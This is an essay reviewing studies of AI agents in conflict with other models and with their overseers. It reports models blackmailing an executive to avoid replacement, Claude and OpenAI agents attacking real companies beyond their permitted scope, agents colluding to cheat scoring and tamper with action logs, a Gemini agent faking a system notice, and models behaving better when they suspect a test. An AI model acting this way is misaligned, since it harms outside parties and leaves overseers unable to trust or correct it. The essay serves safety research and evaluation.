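None of the AI systems in the studies below is a superior agent, because people could still switch them off. But researchers have put them in conflict with other models and with their overseers, and in 2026 several attacked outside companies during tests. Their behaviour is the only direct evidence of how artificial agents treat those in their way.

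### Games between models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four language models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) play a simple war game. In each round, two players simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, so attacking a peaceful opponent was best and being attacked while doing nothing was worst. Chupilkin then changed one feature of the game at a time and ran 20 games per model for each version.

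| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack, all models | Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0% |
| Three players | 81% | 30% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 0% |

Knowing which round is the last undermines cooperation. No rounds follow the tenth, so both players should attack in it. If both expect that, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Some models wrote this argument out before attacking, and 60 of the 80 games with a known ending were over in the first round.

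Across all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. The samples are small, though, so even where none of 20 games ended in an attack, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The prompt told the models that a successful surprise attack was the best possible result, so a model that attacked was partly just following its instructions. These figures therefore don't show that the models like war, and the game is not a true Hobbesian trap. Some of the models' stated reasons, however, reflect the kind of fear that drives such a trap. GPT-5, for example, wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff".

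Letting the players exchange messages reduced attacks, even though nothing forced them to keep their word. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that anyone who wanted to stop cooperating should announce the attack a round ahead. The number of games in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number in which only one side attacked rose slightly, from 25 to 27, so a trusting player was about as likely to suffer a one-sided attack as before.

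Models may also cooperate when they expect the other side to choose as they do. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that a model was no more cooperative towards a copy of itself than towards a stranger whose choices it expected to match its own. This looks like Hofstadter's superrationality, which gives a model little reason to cooperate with a weaker party that thinks differently. The same instruction to be "rational" also pushed different model families in opposite directions, so the results don't support general claims about how AI behaves in such games.

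Deception is harder to measure than attack. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated world where they gathered resources and talked freely. The prompt did not mention deception. Agents whose goals were fully aligned with one another deceived in 29% of their messages, compared with 22% for agents with competing goals. The competing agents talked less and hoarded resources, and when they planned to mislead, they mostly did it by keeping quiet, so they were not really more honest. Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold between the early and late rounds, as resources ran out.

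Faults in a test can also be mistaken for traits of the model. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) rechecked 1,855 interactions among seven models. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return blank answers, which the software replaced with fixed moves without reporting it. This made the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, invalid. In the valid answers, the models' tendency to bluff still ranged from 11% to 73%.

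### When one model is stronger than another

Comparisons between models of unequal ability are more relevant, because the stronger model is in something like the position of a superior agent. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, had models negotiate over the division of items, a diplomatic agreement and a shared budget. It ranked the models' ability by a public leaderboard and compared each result with a standard of fairness. For the first two games, the standard was the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If two equally placed negotiators divide 10 points, the fair deal is 5 each, because 5 × 5 = 25 while 7 × 3 = 21. A stronger model that got 7 points would have 2 more than its fair share.

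Stronger models generally did better in all three games. They showed the clearest signs of taking more than their fair share in the first two, while in the budget game the main problem was that models failed to coordinate when money was short. A few early experiments with more than two players suggest that the advantage can persist or grow as coalitions form. This isn't hostility, since the weaker side can still gain from a deal that gives it 3 points instead of 5, but it fits the warning that trade doesn't determine who gets most of the benefit.

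*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with equal standing that each served a different person. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served everybody, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. Teams of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 12%, compared with 32% for a single Sonnet 5 agent.

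Much of the damage came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank another agent's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so some of it may have been a sensible sacrifice of unimportant work, though the people whose jobs were cancelled would still have had reason to complain.

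Agents also caused harm by holding back. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, they had to move a routine appointment to fit in each urgent patient. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they had usually booked a later day rather than disturb anyone else. Clarifying the priorities in a sentence or two raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Since such a small change removed most of the failures, ill will probably didn't cause them.

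Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked whether models treat one another as beings they could benefit or harm. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in seven settings. In one setting, a model had to meet a deadline on a shared computer when a second agent arrived that couldn't start work unless the first gave up some of its places in the queue. Grok gave up places most often, although it showed little concern for other agents in most other settings. Some agents that were refused places tried to trick the agent that had refused them. One Gemini agent faked a system notice to tell the other that the exercise was over and that it should cancel its jobs. The agents that received such messages generally recognised the deception.

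Claude, GPT and Gemini were kinder when they were in charge. They offered comfort in 43% of cases where a subordinate had received abusive comments, but supported a struggling equal in only 14% of cases. But comforting words take almost no effort, and no model filed a complaint about the abuse in more than 10% of its trials.

Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than other models. Claude also showed more concern when it had to give up little to help and when the other model was larger. A superior agent with similar tendencies might have little concern left for humans who occupied valuable land. But the tests only involved AI models as recipients, so they don't show how Claude ranks people.

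Cassel and colleagues stress that their results describe behaviour and do not establish motive. A model may share a queue because it cares about the other agent, or because sharing serves some larger aim. They also warn that AIs' concern for one another could be dangerous, since it might lead one system to protect another from monitoring or shutdown. Anthropic employs or funds researchers on both this study and *Worse Together*, and its models perform well in both. Sonnet's low attack rate in Chupilkin's Oxford study provides some independent support for these favourable results.

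### Conflict with overseers

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of conflict between an AI and the people in charge of it. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the company's new goals also clashed with the model's, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it.

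All of these models are now old, and the researchers had deliberately left them with few other ways to achieve their goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it said it thought the situation was real (55%) than when it said it was in a test (6.5%). This gap is the study's most important result for judging later models, because developers can't rely on a good test result if a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

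In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) acknowledged such problems but considered most current models fairly well aligned. He remained very worried about future ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved the models' aims or taught them to do well on the tests.

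More recent evidence comes from simulations that Anthropic built after the incidents described below, in which a model could complete its task only by going outside the area its overseers had permitted. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the situation was simulated. Because they were right, nobody knows how well the 30% figure predicts what they would do in a real situation.

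### Attacks on real companies

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Each began as a security exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. An unreleased research model convinced itself that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. The fourth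 case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it less closely.

To tell error from indifference, Anthropic reran the models from points in the middle of each incident and checked whether correcting the mistake changed their behaviour. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, which suggests that it had mostly misjudged what it was allowed to do.

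Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. When separate copies of the model looked at each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. In reruns, stronger hints made it much more likely to say that the internet might be real, but hardly changed what it did. Telling it outright that the target was live stopped it from carrying out its original plan, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

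So Mythos 5 was only weakly reluctant to harm real people, and it interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond their task, tried to hide what they had done or worked with other agents. A separate case suggests that the faulty setup does not fully explain the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

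*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes a much larger incident involving OpenAI's models in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents separately on security problems, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find out how the scoring worked.

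The agents recognised that this attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. At least 20% of the agents METR examined showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. Their stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people.

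The agents' loyalty to one another made them more dangerous to outsiders, much as human groups that cooperate well can make better armies. Cassel and colleagues caution that this loyalty may not have been altruism, since agents that saw the whole group as themselves would have had a selfish reason to make sacrifices for it.

| Agents | What they apparently understood | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
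| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but they thought it was a permitted target | Error, with too little care to check |
| Anthropic's research model | They thought the internet was a replica | Error, probably with some indifference |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Strong signs that the systems were real, which they explained away | Indifference, helped by self-serving error |
| OpenAI's agents | The attack was unethical and outside their task | Indifference to the victim |

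These cases look like small-scale harm by indifference rather than hostility. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and their plans would have worked just as well if the victims had suffered no damage. People who fear the resource motive would have predicted this. But the models were doing security exercises without their usual safeguards, so these cases are a poor sample of how they behave in ordinary use. METR's investigation was also limited because it relied heavily on AI to read the records, couldn't question the main model involved, and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse.

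Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between AI safety researchers, who mostly treat such incidents as a crisis of alignment, and the cybersecurity community. Better security could have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But the models' willingness to act as they did matters more than the weak security for predicting how a superior agent would behave, because such an agent could presumably get past good security.

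Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs of this severity, or roughly one in 70 million. But in a simulation of the situation that led to the worst of them, the same model was willing to do serious harm 80% of the time. The overall rate was so low mainly because models were rarely in that situation.

### From weak agents to strong ones

In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behaviour, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out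 misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they had only the report to go on.

A safety argument that relies on models' limited capabilities will stop holding as the models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the limited capabilities of the much weaker Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

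Good behaviour by a weak agent is poor evidence about how a strong one would behave, because agents with very different aims have the same reason to behave well while they are weak. Suppose 80% of possible AI systems are harmless, 10% are careless and cause harm in one test out of a hundred, and 10% would do harm only if nobody could stop them. Now suppose a system passes 500 tests. A careless system would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007), but a system waiting for power would pass every time, as a harmless one would. The probability that the system is waiting for power therefore rises slightly, from 10% to 11%, because the tests have almost ruled out carelessness.

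Such a system needn't be plotting. It might never have faced a choice in which harming people was the easiest way to reach its goal, and have no settled way of acting when it does. Routine tests would miss this too.

Rohan Subramani, writing as RohanS (2026) in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, gave about a 90% chance that current AI systems do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of tasks. If so, he thought it 80% likely that this would remain true of early superintelligent systems, for a combined probability of 72%. He still leaned towards a risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, because of the rare cases in which such systems would not do what was intended. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed and thought most of the danger came from systems that consistently had large unintended goals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about current systems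 would also be true of human slaves. Enslaved people may do what their owners want almost every day, but this is little evidence of what they would do if they were free.

Bad behaviour by weak agents is also difficult to extrapolate to more capable ones. A model that attacks a company because it mistakes a real network for a simulated one may stop making that mistake as it becomes more capable. But if a model correctly identifies the network as real and attacks it regardless of the harm, greater ability won't necessarily correct that fault and may make it more harmful. Whether an attack came from error or indifference is therefore more useful for predicting future behaviour than the amount of damage so far.

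Tests would be better evidence if they gave a model what looked like a real chance to gain power. In the example above, the odds after 500 ordinary tests are eight to one that the system is harmless rather than waiting. Suppose a waiting system would take a convincing opportunity half the time. Each refusal then doubles the odds, so after five refusals they are 256 to 1, and the chance that the system is waiting is about 0.4%. But if the system recognises all five opportunities as tests, it will refuse them whatever its aims, and the odds stay at eight to one.

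Researchers could also measure how a model's behaviour changes as its advantage grows. The Princeton thesis took a step in this direction by comparing unequal negotiators. If a model took no more than its fair share from both slightly weaker and far weaker opponents, that would be better evidence of restraint than good behaviour towards equals. If its share grew steadily with the gap, that would be a warning, even if each deal looked harmless.

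Another approach is to find out why a model behaves well. Anthropic changes one fact and reruns the model, which can distinguish a model that stops because it might cause harm from one that stops because someone is watching. In one such test, Mythos 5 admitted 27% of the time that its actions might cause real harm when a note said that the operators wouldn't read its answer, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could also help, though Anthropic found their results only weakly suggestive in these incidents.

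Predictions made in advance would be harder to dismiss as luck. Za and colleagues used five to ten sample scenarios to forecast how a model would behave in other games of the same general kind, and explained about half of the variation on average. A more useful test would be to use one generation of models to predict how the next, stronger one will treat people, and then check. Developers could repeat this test with each generation, but only while they could still stop a model that didn't behave as predicted.
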